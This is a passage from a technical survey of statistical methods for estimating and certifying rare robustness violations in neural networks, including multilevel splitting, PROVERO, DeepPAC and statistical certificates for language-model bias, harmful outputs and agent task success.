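Without step 5, the population would soon consist of copies of a few of the original draws. The moves have to spread the copies out so that they follow the right distribution, which is the original one restricted to inputs with s(x) ≥ Lⱼ, where Lⱼ is the current level. Webb and colleagues used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. From a sample x it proposes a nearby point x′, and accepts it with probability

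min { 1, π(x′) g(x | x′) / ( π(x) g(x′ | x) ) },

where π is the density of the restricted distribution and g(x′ | x) is the density of proposing x′ from x. With uniform noise and a symmetric proposal, the fraction is 1 if x′ lies in the perturbation region and meets the level, and 0 otherwise. In that case the algorithm simply tries small random steps and rejects any that leave the region or fall below the level. After enough steps, the position of a sample hardly depends on where it started.

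Large steps explore faster but are rejected more often. Webb and colleagues adjusted the step size for each sample to keep the acceptance rate near 23%, halving it when the rate was too low and multiplying it by 1.02 when the rate was too high.

### A run with eight levels

Suppose that random noise changes a classifier's margin by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 1, and that the margin at the original input is 5.45. The true violation probability is then about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, a run would go roughly as follows:

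| Step | Level of s | Share at or above the level | Running estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.17 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | −3.12 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | −2.36 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | −1.73 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | −1.19 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | −0.70 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

At step 8, about 2,500 of the 10,000 samples are violations. The value that a tenth of the samples reach is therefore positive, so the algorithm sets the level to zero and stops. A developer could use the violations for retraining.

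If the samples at each level were independent, the squared relative errors of the eight factors would add up. Each of the first seven contributes 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009 and the last contributes 0.0003. The total is 0.0066, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about six billion runs of the network to match that accuracy. The number of runs for splitting is proportional to N × M × the number of levels. With M = 1,000, splitting takes 80 million runs, about 75 times fewer than plain sampling.

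When violations are more common, plain sampling needs fewer runs than splitting. At p = 10⁻⁴, splitting with the same settings takes 40 million runs, while plain sampling reaches the same accuracy with about 2.8 million.

### Stopping when there is nothing to find

If the network is robust, so that no input in the region is a violation, the algorithm never stops, because the levels keep rising towards the highest value of s without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore added a cut-off, P_min. The algorithm stops and returns zero once its running estimate drops below P_min, since the estimate can never rise again.

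Any estimate that a longer run produced would have been smaller than P_min. But that estimate may be wrong, and the algorithm gives no confidence level for the claim that p itself is below P_min. When the algorithm returns a positive estimate, it has always found actual violations.

### Collision detection and image classifiers

The first experiment tested whether splitting could reproduce the answers of formal verifiers. It used a small six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 500 properties that verifiers had already decided. Of these, 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. Webb and colleagues ran splitting with N = 10,000, ρ = 0.1 and M = 1,000, and compared it with ten billion plain draws per property.

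Both methods returned zero for all 328 properties that cannot be violated. Splitting found violations of the other 172, but plain sampling found none for eight of these. Ten billion draws would almost certainly find a violation if p were above 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p was probably lower than that for the eight properties. The splitting estimates varied very little over 30 runs, and they agreed with plain sampling wherever it had found enough violations to give a reliable estimate.

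A typical splitting run took around 3 seconds and a plain run about 3 minutes. This sixty-fold difference is a fair comparison for the rarest properties. For others it overstates the advantage of splitting, because the plain runs used ten billion draws even where a few thousand would have been enough.

The choice of ρ mattered more than the number of samples, N. Changing N from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference, but raising ρ to 0.25 or 0.5 biased the estimates unless M was large. This is probably because a larger ρ requires more levels (for a probability of 10⁻⁸, 27 at ρ = 0.5 instead of 8 at ρ = 0.1), and the moves at each level add a little error.

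The next tests used image classifiers and uniform noise in an ℓ∞ ball. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, the network had two hidden layers of 256 units. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes, while five billion plain draws took about twenty. On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many inputs, needed more moves.

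The largest network was a DenseNet with about two million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100. Memory limited the population to 300 samples. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while the plain baseline of five million draws took about an hour. The two methods agreed, but five million draws can estimate p to within 10% only when p is at least about 2 × 10⁻⁵. For rarer violations, the evidence for splitting's accuracy is that its estimates stabilised as M increased.

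### Comparison with Wong and Kolter's certificates

Wong and Kolter published a method in 2018 that trains a network to have a good worst-case bound and uses the same bound to certify individual inputs. Webb and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST in the ordinary way for 100 passes through the data, then for another 100 with Wong and Kolter's method, aiming for robustness up to ε = 0.1. At various points they estimated p for 50 test images at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with P_min = exp(−250).

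Robust training made violations rarer at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, most images already had an estimate of zero before robust training, and at ε = 0.3, violations became more common again after about 20 passes. A yes-or-no certificate would not have shown the increase at ε = 0.3.

The share of images that Wong and Kolter's method certifies is a lower bound on the share that are robust, because every image it certifies is robust. The share for which splitting gives an estimate of zero is an upper bound, because splitting never finds a violation around a robust image. Computing the certificates exhausted the GPU's memory at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, and at ε = 0.1 until the 32nd pass of robust training, whereas splitting did not run out of memory.

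However, an upper bound of this kind is easy to obtain. A gradient-based attack also never finds a violation around a robust image, takes far fewer runs of the network and is designed to find isolated violations. The experiment did not include such an attack, so it doesn't show whether splitting gives the tighter bound.

### Does splitting emulate formal verification?

Webb and colleagues wrote that their approach could "exactly emulate formal verification approaches" for properties that can be violated. The collision-detection results support this claim for a network with six inputs, but not for images. The linear classifier with 3,072 inputs from the opening section has a violation probability of around 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ or less, far below the cut-off of exp(−250), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, so splitting would stop after 109 levels and return zero. Even with perfect sampling and no cut-off, finding a violation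 would take at least 500 levels and, with the settings above, five billion runs of the network.

The number of inputs explains the difference. Suppose the violations fill a box inside the perturbation region. With six inputs, a box that covers a fiftieth of each input's range has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and splitting can detect it in eleven levels. With 3,072 inputs, a box that covers half of each input's range has a probability of about 10⁻⁹²⁵.

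Webb and colleagues conceded much of this. They wrote that users facing an effective adversary may care more about the distance to the closest violation than about how common violations are, and that the method may miss violations whose total probability is below P_min or exactly zero. They recommended the method for networks too large to verify, for cases where some violations are inevitable, and for changes that arise by chance.

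### The problem of imperfect mixing

Even when p is well above P_min, the estimate can be wrong. The adaptive splitting estimate is unbiased if s(X) has a continuous distribution and the samples at each level come from exactly the right distribution. Metropolis–Hastings moves sample from exactly that distribution only in the limit of infinitely many steps.

The danger is greatest when violations lie in an isolated pocket. Suppose s rises gently towards a broad area without violations, and all the violations are in a small pocket elsewhere. The few early samples that land near the pocket may have ordinary scores, so the algorithm discards them as the level rises. Small random steps cannot move the remaining samples to the pocket, because every path there passes through points below the current level. The run then approaches the highest value of s in the broad area and returns an estimate of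 zero. Repeated runs may all return zero, so a small spread between runs does not prove that the estimate is accurate.

### A hypothesis test with two samples

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) addresses the missing confidence level by turning splitting into a test of whether p is below a limit θ. The test has a probability of at most δ of certifying a network for which p is above θ.

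Their procedure, called Last Particle, discards only the lowest-scoring sample at each step and replaces it with a new one that scores higher. For a sample drawn from the distribution above the current level L, the share of inputs above L that score higher than it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the network. The negative logarithm of that share is therefore exponentially distributed with mean 1. The lowest of N samples corresponds to the smallest of N such values, which is exponential with mean 1/N. So each step increases −ln P(s(X) > L) by 1/N on average, and the number of steps before the level reaches zero has a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p).

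With N = 2 and θ = 10⁻³⁰, the level would reach zero after 138 steps on average for a network with p = θ. For δ = 0.01, the procedure certifies the network if the level is still negative after 167 steps. With 40 random moves per step, the test takes about 6,700 runs of the network. Certifying the same limit with plain draws would take 4.6 × 10³⁰ runs, even if none violated the property. The number of runs grows in proportion to ln(1/θ) for Last Particle, compared with 1/θ for plain draws.

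These formulas are exact for any N, even N = 2, so the guarantee is non-asymptotic in N. But they assume that every replacement is an independent draw from the distribution above the current level. Tit and colleagues prove that the result approaches this ideal exponentially fast as the number of random moves increases, if the proposals can reach every part of the input space with at least some fixed probability. They do not show that 40 moves are enough for a particular network. With N = 2, each replacement starts from the only other sample, so the method depends heavily on good mixing. *BaB-prob* (2025) avoids the problem by computing guaranteed bounds on the violation probability without sampling.

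#### Nine false certificates

Tit and colleagues compared Last Particle with ERAN, a complete verifier, on 225 cases from the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with the limit set at θ = 10⁻⁵⁰. Last Particle certified all 107 cases that ERAN proved. It correctly rejected 103 of the 112 cases in which ERAN found that the property did not hold, but certified the other nine. ERAN did not decide the remaining six cases. Last Particle certified two of them and rejected four.

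The paper attributes the nine errors to a limit that was not low enough, and reports that ten repeated runs gave the same decisions. The limit is hard to accept as the cause because the networks have only five inputs. A box of violations with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰ would have to cover less than 10⁻¹⁰ of the range of at least one input, which is finer than 32-bit arithmetic can usually resolve. Some of the nine errors may involve ties, which occupy no volume. Otherwise, poor mixing seems a more likely cause, and would also explain why the errors were repeatable.

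On MNIST, the comparison was with DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier based on linear relaxation. The limit was θ = 10⁻³⁵:

| ε | Certified by DeepPoly | Certified by Last Particle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

DeepPoly took 6 to 9 seconds per image and Last Particle took about one. As in the comparison with Wong and Kolter, the true share of robust images lies between the two columns, which differ by 63 percentage points at ε = 0.1.

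Last Particle also ran on full-sized photographs from ImageNet, with θ = 10⁻¹⁵. At ε = 0.02 it certified 81 of 100 images for ResNet50 and 71 of 100 for MobileNet, using around 1,400 to 1,500 network runs per image.

### Following the gradient

Random steps explore thousands of dimensions slowly. Gradients can guide the search better, and backpropagation computes the gradient of the margin with respect to the input with about as much computation as one or two extra runs of the network. Standard splitting cannot make much use of this gradient because, with uniform noise, the density at each level is constant above the cut-off and zero below it. The gradient of the density therefore gives no direction in which to move.

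Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual penalty. Let V(x) be the margin when it is positive and zero otherwise, so that V is zero exactly on the violations. Their method multiplies the original density by exp(−βV(x)) and increases β in steps. At β = 0 this is the original distribution. As β goes to infinity, only violations keep any weight. The violation probability is again a product of manageable factors:

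p = E₀[exp(−β₁V)] × E₁[exp(−(β₂ − β₁)V)] × …

Here Eⱼ is the average over the distribution with β = βⱼ. Because the penalty changes smoothly, the moves can follow its gradient. The simpler version, Langevin sampling, takes a step in the direction of higher density and adds random noise. Hamiltonian sampling gives each sample a random velocity and simulates several steps of motion, so the sample can travel further before the method accepts or rejects its new position.

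Tit and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased, but an unbiased estimator can still give a poor estimate on most runs. For example, an estimator that returned zero 99 times in 100 and 100p the other time would be unbiased. They note that rare-event estimators tend to behave like this, with many results that are too low and a few that are far too high. The usual proof of unbiasedness requires a schedule of β values fixed in advance, whereas their algorithm chooses the next value from the current samples.

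The gradient helped most with the rarest violations. On a linear model with a known answer, the advantage was modest at p = 10⁻⁶ and clear at p = 10⁻¹². On an MNIST network with ε = 0.15, the splitting code of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500 moves per level to match a reference value from a very long run, while the Hamiltonian version needed 10. With fewer than 500 moves, the older code's estimates were much too low. The MNIST results are averages of log₁₀ p, which are lower when the estimates vary a lot, so they may exaggerate the older method's bias. Langevin sampling did slightly better than the more elaborate Hamiltonian version.

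Standard splitting does worse on ImageNet. For a photograph classified by ResNet18, a network with about 11 million parameters, it returned an estimate of zero even with the largest populations and numbers of moves tested, although the gradient-based methods found violations around the same photograph. The test covers only one image and populations of at most 512 samples, but it confirms that an estimate of zero can result from poor sampling.

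### Later methods

Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, used importance sampling instead of levels. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which violations are common, and weights each draw by the ratio of the original density to the new one to correct for the change. An adversarial attack shows where to centre the new distribution. The method gave accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Tit and Furon acknowledge that it depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet photographs. Webb and colleagues had avoided importance sampling because it scales poorly with dimension.

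Splitting is also too slow to run on each of the many thousands of inputs needed to assess a whole network. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, observed that when the perturbation region is small, the margin under random noise is close to normally distributed. The probability p can then be estimated quickly from the margin's mean μ and standard deviation σ, as the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds μ/σ. This extrapolates from typical changes to extremely rare ones, where a small departure from normality greatly affects the estimate. Li and colleagues therefore use splitting to calibrate the quick estimates.

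*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the margin with a score learned from examples of failures. On 100 MNIST images, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a conventional splitting method, which overestimated the average violation probability by a factor of 2.4. However, that probability was about 0.004, which 25,000 plain draws would estimate to within 10%, so the experiment is a poor test of performance on rare events.

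*SCARCE* also guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate never exceeds 1/δ times the true value, even if the user stops the run early. At 99% confidence, the estimate can therefore be up to 100 times the true value. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can be too low, which is the dangerous error in a safety assessment. The proof assumes that the estimate at each level is not too high on average, and a method that always returned zero would satisfy both the assumption and the guarantee.

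Other recent work applies the same ideas to language models, where the rare event is an unwanted output. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses rising levels of severity to find prompts that lead to harmful responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt distribution and the model unchanged, but repeatedly shifts computation towards partial responses that seem likely to end in the rare event.

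*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with known answers. Parulekar and Liu estimated the probability that a random input makes a small transformer choose a particular next token, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and took reference values from about 4.3 billion plain samples. Wu and Hilton had tried importance sampling on this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using gradients to search for inputs that produce the token. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no such inputs, so the estimate was zero.

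Splitting is hard to apply to text because text cannot change by small amounts. Parulekar and Liu instead fitted a probability distribution to the network's internal values just before the output layer, and ran splitting with Langevin moves on those values. This reduced the number of zero estimates. But the theory then applies to the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one. They traced several severe underestimates to this mismatch rather than to poor mixing. A cruder method that tends to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety assessor might.

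## Testing whether violations are rarer than a set limit: PROVERO

Multilevel splitting can reach very small violation probabilities, but its estimates are reliable only if the random moves mix well. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* by returning to independent draws. Their tool, PROVERO, only decides whether the violation probability p is below a user-chosen limit θ, which is easier than estimating p. It needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on networks whose weights are secret or that use random noise internally.

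### Two hypotheses and a gap

No practical number of draws can separate p = 0.01 from p = 0.010001, because the two produce almost the same counts. The user therefore chooses a gap η as well as an error probability δ, and PROVERO decides between two hypotheses:

p ≤ θ  or  p > θ + η.

PROVERO should answer yes with probability at least 1 − δ if p ≤ θ, and no with probability at least 1 − δ if p > θ + η. If θ < p ≤ θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

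Because of the gap between θ and θ + η, a network with p just below θ + η may pass every time. A yes therefore supports the claim p ≤ θ + η, not p ≤ θ. Baluta and colleagues set θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001 in their largest experiment, so a yes there supports the claim that p is at most 0.0011, which is eleven times θ.

### A test with a fixed number of draws

PROVERO's basic test takes N draws, computes the share p̂ that are violations, and answers yes if p̂ is at or below a cut-off t between θ and θ + η. Let a be the distance from θ up to t, and b the distance from t up to θ + η, so that a + b = η. Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a count strays from its mean, control both errors:

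P(p̂ ≥ θ + a) ≤ exp(−Na² / 3θ)  when p = θ

P(p̂ ≤ θ + η − b) ≤ exp(−Nb² / 2(θ + η))  when p = θ + η

Values of p further from the gap make each error less likely still. Setting both bounds equal to δ, solving for a and b, and using a + b = η gives

N = ln(1/δ) × ( √(3θ) + √(2(θ + η)) )² / η².

With θ = η = δ = 0.01, the test uses 6,415 draws, and the network passes if at most 93 are violations. A clean-run test, by contrast, fails a network at the first violation, however small p is.

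If η equals θ, N ≈ 13.9 ln(1/δ)/θ, which grows in proportion to 1/θ, as the number of samples for a clean run does. If η is much smaller than θ, N is about 9.9 θ ln(1/δ)/η², so halving η quadruples N.

As with a clean run, network size affects the time per draw but not the number of draws. On the ImageNet networks that Baluta and colleagues tested, a draw took about 3 milliseconds. At that speed, with η = θ and δ = 0.01, the fixed test would take about three minutes for θ = 10⁻³, 53 hours for 10⁻⁶ and six years for 10⁻⁹. In the splitting-based test of Tit and colleagues, the number of draws grows only with ln(1/θ), but the draws are no longer independent.

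### Stopping early when the answer is clear

If p is far from θ, a much cheaper test is enough. PROVERO therefore runs a series of fixed tests with wide gaps before it tries the narrow one. They come in two kinds:

- A *proving* test compares p ≤ θ₁ with p > θ, for some θ₁ below θ. If it answers yes, PROVERO stops and answers yes.
- A *refuting* test compares p ≤ θ + η with p > θ₂, for some θ₂ above θ + η. If it answers no, PROVERO stops and answers no.

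PROVERO ignores any other result. It alternates between the two kinds of test, halving the gap and drawing fresh samples each time. Once neither gap is wider than η, it runs the original test of θ against θ + η and accepts its result.

Take θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. The fixed test needs 4.58 million draws whatever p is. The adaptive version starts with a proving test of p = 0 against p > 0.1, which takes 152 draws and answers yes only if none is a violation. Next come a refuting test with 37 draws, a proving test of 0.05 against 0.1 with 2,110, and a refuting test of 0.101 against 0.55 with 96. The totals depend heavily on p:

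| True p | Answer | Draws, fixed test | Draws, adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | yes | 4.58 million | 152 in 98% of runs |
| 0.01 | yes | 4.58 million | 152 or 2,299 |
| 0.3 | no | 4.58 million | 2,395 or fewer in most runs |
| 0.1 | yes | 4.58 million | about 14.9 million |

In the last row, p is exactly at the limit, and the adaptive version takes more than three times as many draws as the fixed test. PROVERO discards the draws from every inconclusive test, and each test must meet a stricter error limit than δ.

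That stricter limit is what keeps the total error under control. PROVERO runs at most

n = 3 + log₂(θ/η) + log₂((1 − θ − η)/η)

tests, where a negative logarithm counts as zero, and allows each an error probability of δ/n. The final answer is wrong only if the test that produced it was wrong. The probability that any of the n tests errs is at most the sum of their error probabilities, n × δ/n = δ. This argument doesn't require the tests to be independent. In the example n is about 19.5, which raises the logarithm in the sample formula from 4.6 to 7.6.

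However, the bound on the probability that p̂ is too high holds only if a is no larger than θ (or θ + η in a refuting test), and the wide early gaps break this condition. With θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first refuting test in the published algorithm takes 17 draws and rejects the network if even one is a violation. A network with p = 0.001 should pass, but it has a 1.7% chance of failing at this step, which is more than the 1% allowed for the whole algorithm. The bound on the probability that p̂ is too low has no such condition, so the guarantee for a yes answer still holds, and only rejections are less reliable than the theorem states. Using exact binomial probabilities instead of the Chernoff bounds would fix this.

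### What the experiments measured

Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 33 MNIST networks with about 3,000 to 90,000 hidden units and five ImageNet networks, including VGG16 and ResNet50, with 15 to 50 million hidden units. They took 100 images per network and dropped the misclassified ones. They drew changes to the images uniformly from ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.01 to 0.25 for MNIST and ℓ2 balls of radius 2/255 to 14/255 for ImageNet, for 36,971 cases in all. PROVERO gave a yes or no within 10 minutes in over 95% of the MNIST cases and within about 33 minutes in over 98% of the ImageNet cases. It averaged about 30 seconds per image on MNIST.

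The ImageNet radii are very small for random noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, random noise at the largest radius changes each of VGG16's 150,528 input values by about 0.04 of a brightness step, so rounding to whole steps would usually restore the original image.

The paper reports that PROVERO used 687 times fewer draws than direct estimation at θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001. The ratio is this large because the estimation formula, 12 ln(1/δ)/η², does not depend on θ and gives 55 million draws. Early stopping did not produce the saving, because PROVERO skips tests no wider than η, and a proving test is never wider than θ, which was no larger than η in every experiment. PROVERO therefore never ran a proving test, and a robust network always had to go through to the final test. The median of 83,121 draws is exactly what the algorithm takes when nothing stops it early. A single fixed test with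 the same θ, η and δ needs only 18,996 draws, and one based on exact binomial probabilities needs about 10,550. If the tester sees no violations, 4,185 draws are enough to establish p < 0.0011 at the same confidence.

The evaluation compared PROVERO with the deterministic verifier ERAN, using ERAN's zonotope analysis, which is sound but incomplete. ERAN's more precise DeepPoly analysis ran out of memory on the same machine. On MNIST, the zonotope analysis left more than half of the cases undecided at radii above 0.05, and ERAN always timed out on the ImageNet networks. Wherever ERAN proved robustness, PROVERO also answered yes, as it should. But a yes from PROVERO doesn't rule out violations in the region, so the cases that only PROVERO decided don't show that it is the stronger verifier.

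Baluta and colleagues also proposed measuring adversarial hardness, the largest radius at which PROVERO still answers yes for θ = 0.001. For 25 images per network, they compared it with the smallest change that a projected gradient descent attack needed. The correlation averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.58 for Inception-v3 to 0.98 for a small MNIST network. A strong correlation would be expected, because Franceschi and colleagues found that the radius at which random noise causes errors is roughly proportional to the worst-case distance. Hardness may therefore help to rank images or networks by robustness when no gradients are available, but it doesn't give the distance to the nearest violation, which can be many times smaller.

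The last experiment used a CIFAR-10 network trained with PixelDP, a defence that adds noise inside the network and averages the output. ERAN cannot analyse such a network, but PROVERO can treat each noisy run as a random draw. It returned "yes" for θ = η = 0.01 at five times the radius that PixelDP certifies. Each image took 20,753 draws, and each draw required 25 passes through the network, so the test took about 25 minutes per image.

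### The same counting for language models

For a language model, each draw is a random prompt and a violation is a response that fails some check. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues for statistical certificates partly because white-box verifiers lose too much precision on models this large, and because companies don't release the weights of many leading models. A worst-case certificate would also be pointless for most safety properties, because people have already found jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training.

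Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, certified how often a model treats demographic groups alike. They started from a fixed pair of prompts that differ only in a demographic term, such as a request to complete a sentence about a profession for a man or for a woman. A generator put the same random prefix before both prompts, the model answered each, and an automatic detector D returned 0 if it found no biased difference. The certified quantity is

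P( D(L(P₁), L(P₂)) = 0 ),

where L(P) is the model's response to prompt P and the randomness comes from the prefix. For each pair they drew 50 prefixes and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval at 95% confidence. These are the average limits over 250 pairs about gender and professions:

| Model | Prefix of random tokens | Prefix mixed from known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.93 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
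| GPT-4 | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.22 to 0.42 |

Mistral-7B looks almost unbiased in one column and heavily biased in the other, although the questions and the detector are the same. A certificate that "Mistral-7B is unbiased with probability at least 0.92" would therefore be meaningless without the prefix distribution. Random tokens give every jailbreak of the chosen length some chance of appearing, but a particular 20-token prefix from a vocabulary of 32,000 has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. The certificate therefore gives no protection against someone who searches for a good jailbreak, just as a certificate for uniform noise on an image gives none against an attacker who knows the weights.

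The lower limits near 0.93 reflect the sample size. With 50 draws and no biased response, the interval runs from 0.929 to 1, so even a perfect model could not get a higher lower limit. Certifying 0.999 would take about 3,700 draws per pair with no biased response. Each interval also has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so on average up to 12 or 13 of the 250 may miss it.

The claim also depends on the detector, which matched human judgement in 76% of cases on the gender prompts. Refusals generally count as unbiased. The 95% confidence accounts for sampling error but not for the detector's mistakes.

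*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) applies the method to factual questions. The prompts come from a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations such as "drug treats disease". A generator picks a random chain of relations, turns it into a question about the last entity, and supplies a text about each entity on the chain. It can also shuffle the texts and add distracting ones. A response is correct if it gives any accepted name for the last entity. The certificate bounds the probability of a correct response to a random prompt from one generator, which might produce questions that start from a given entity, or medical questions that follow one fixed pattern.

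That probability is an average over questions, so a model with a certified lower limit of 0.9 could still get one particular drug interaction wrong every time. Accuracy rose with model size and fell when the prompts contained distracting or shuffled text. The final version appeared as *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026).

Each of these studies needed its own sampling code, and a mistake in that code, such as draws that are not independent, would invalidate the certificate. Lumos is a programming language for specifying the prompt distribution explicitly. Chaudhary and colleagues used it to generate driving scenes and check whether a vision-language model recommends a safe action. For right turns in the rain, Qwen-VL gave a safe response with probability at most 10%. In another test, Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address under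 adversarial prompts, at 95% confidence. For each sampled prompt in the email test, a deterministic verifier bounds the probability of a leak over all the responses the model might generate, so only the prompts need to be sampled.

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to whole conversations. It linked harmful questions with similar meanings in a graph and used random paths through the graph as the user's successive turns. The certified probability of a catastrophic response was at least 70% for the worst model.

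High failure rates like these are informative even if the distribution is artificial, because every counted failure is a response the model gave. But a low failure rate is reassuring only if real prompts resemble the sampled ones. PROVERO has the same limitation because it assumes a known distribution of changes. For images, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* instead searches a set of distributions for the one that makes violations most common.

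### Agents that can try again

An AI agent may attempt a dangerous task many times, and a failure may or may not send it back to the start. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a run of failed tests establishes in this case. It considers a task with several milestones that the agent must pass in order. The evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and records whether it passes.

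Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten tests at each. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case consistent with these 40 failures is a success probability of about 0.088 per milestone, or 0.00006 for four successes in a row. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, four successes in a row can begin at any of B − 3 points in a campaign of B attempts. The probability of completing the task is therefore at most 0.00006 × (B − 3), which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the probability stays below 1% only up to ten attempts.

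Both figures assume that, during deployment, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is never higher than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The tests do not check this assumption, and an agent that learns from its failed attempts could violate it. Limiting only the agent's average success rate would not be enough. If half of all campaigns succeeded at every attempt and the other half never succeeded, each milestone would have an average success rate of 50%, but the agent would complete a two-milestone task in half of its campaigns. With independent attempts at the same rate, it would complete the task within two attempts only a quarter of the time.

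## Bounding outputs with a simple model and a measured error

PROVERO records only a yes or no from each run of the network, but the run also returns a score for every class, which shows how close the input came to violating the property. Other statistical methods use these scores to fit a simple function g to the margin over the perturbation region. They compute the exact minimum of g over the region, then measure how much the margin differs from g on randomly drawn inputs. If the minimum is 5 and the margin almost never differs from g by more than 3, the margin is almost never below 2.

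CROWN also encloses a network between simple functions, but it derives the gap from the weights, so its bounds hold for every input. A gap measured on samples may be too small for some inputs, so it gives only a statistical certificate, but measuring it requires only the network's outputs, as with PROVERO. Control engineers use the same design. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) describes sampling a system's trajectories, training a surrogate (a simpler model of the system) on them, and propagating sets of states through the surrogate.

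### DeepPAC's affine model

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, used an affine function for g, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Their tool, DeepPAC, fits one such function for each class k other than the true class t. The function approximates the score difference

Δₖ(x) = zₖ(x) − zₜ(x),

which is negative as long as the true class is ahead. DeepPAC draws inputs uniformly from the region, runs the network on them and solves a linear program:

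minimise λ subject to |cₖ·x + bₖ − Δₖ(x)| ≤ λ for every sampled x and every k ≠ t.

The unknowns are the weights cₖ, the constants bₖ, and λ, which is the largest error on the samples. An affine function reaches its maximum over an ℓ∞ ball at a corner, as with the linear classifier in the opening section. If the maximum plus λ is negative for every class, DeepPAC certifies the region.

Li and colleagues give a small example with two classes and two inputs between −1 and 1. From 2,182 draws, DeepPAC obtained

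Δ(x) ≈ −22.405 + 2.800x₁ − 9.095x₂, with λ = 9.821.

The maximum of the affine function is −10.51, at (1, −1). Adding λ gives −0.69, so the network passes.

### The scenario approach

An input outside the sample may have an error larger than λ. The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi developed for robust control, limits how common such inputs are. It applies to convex optimisation problems with infinitely many constraints, in this case one for each input in the region. The user keeps only n randomly drawn constraints and solves the smaller problem. If the problem has v unknowns and

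n ≥ (2/θ) ( ln(1/δ) + v ),

then, with confidence 1 − δ, the solution breaks at most a share θ of all the constraints. The small example has four unknowns (two weights, a constant and λ), so θ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 require 2,182 draws.

The number of unknowns matters because at most v of the constraints determine the solution, and removing any other leaves it unchanged. If we make n + 1 draws, set one aside at random and solve the problem with the rest, the solution can violate the constraint from the draw set aside only if that draw is one of the at most v that determine the solution for all n + 1. The probability of this is at most v/(n + 1), averaged over the draws. The theorem turns this average into a bound that holds with a stated confidence.

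DeepPAC needs more draws as the input dimension grows, because every input adds a weight, whereas the number of draws for a clean run stays the same. For MNIST, with 784 inputs and ten classes, the linear program has 7,066 unknowns and would need 1.4 million draws at the same θ and δ. Even at θ = 0.4, the program had more than 630,000 constraints and did not fit into 10 gigabytes of memory.

DeepPAC therefore does most of the fitting in a first stage that carries no guarantee. It fits each class separately on one batch of draws, freezes all but the largest coefficients, and refits the largest ones on a fresh batch. With 8,000 fresh draws, the formula allows 32 adjustable coefficients. DeepPAC then uses a further batch to set a single λ for all classes. Because λ is now the only unknown, the formula requires only 1,582 draws. In fact 688 would be enough, because with the coefficients frozen,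 λ is the largest error in the batch and the clean-run formula applies.

ImageNet photographs have too many inputs even for the first stage, so DeepPAC starts with a grid of 32 × 32 cells and uses one weight per colour for all the pixels in a cell. It then splits each of the most important quarter of the cells into four smaller ones and refits, for six rounds of 20,000 draws each.

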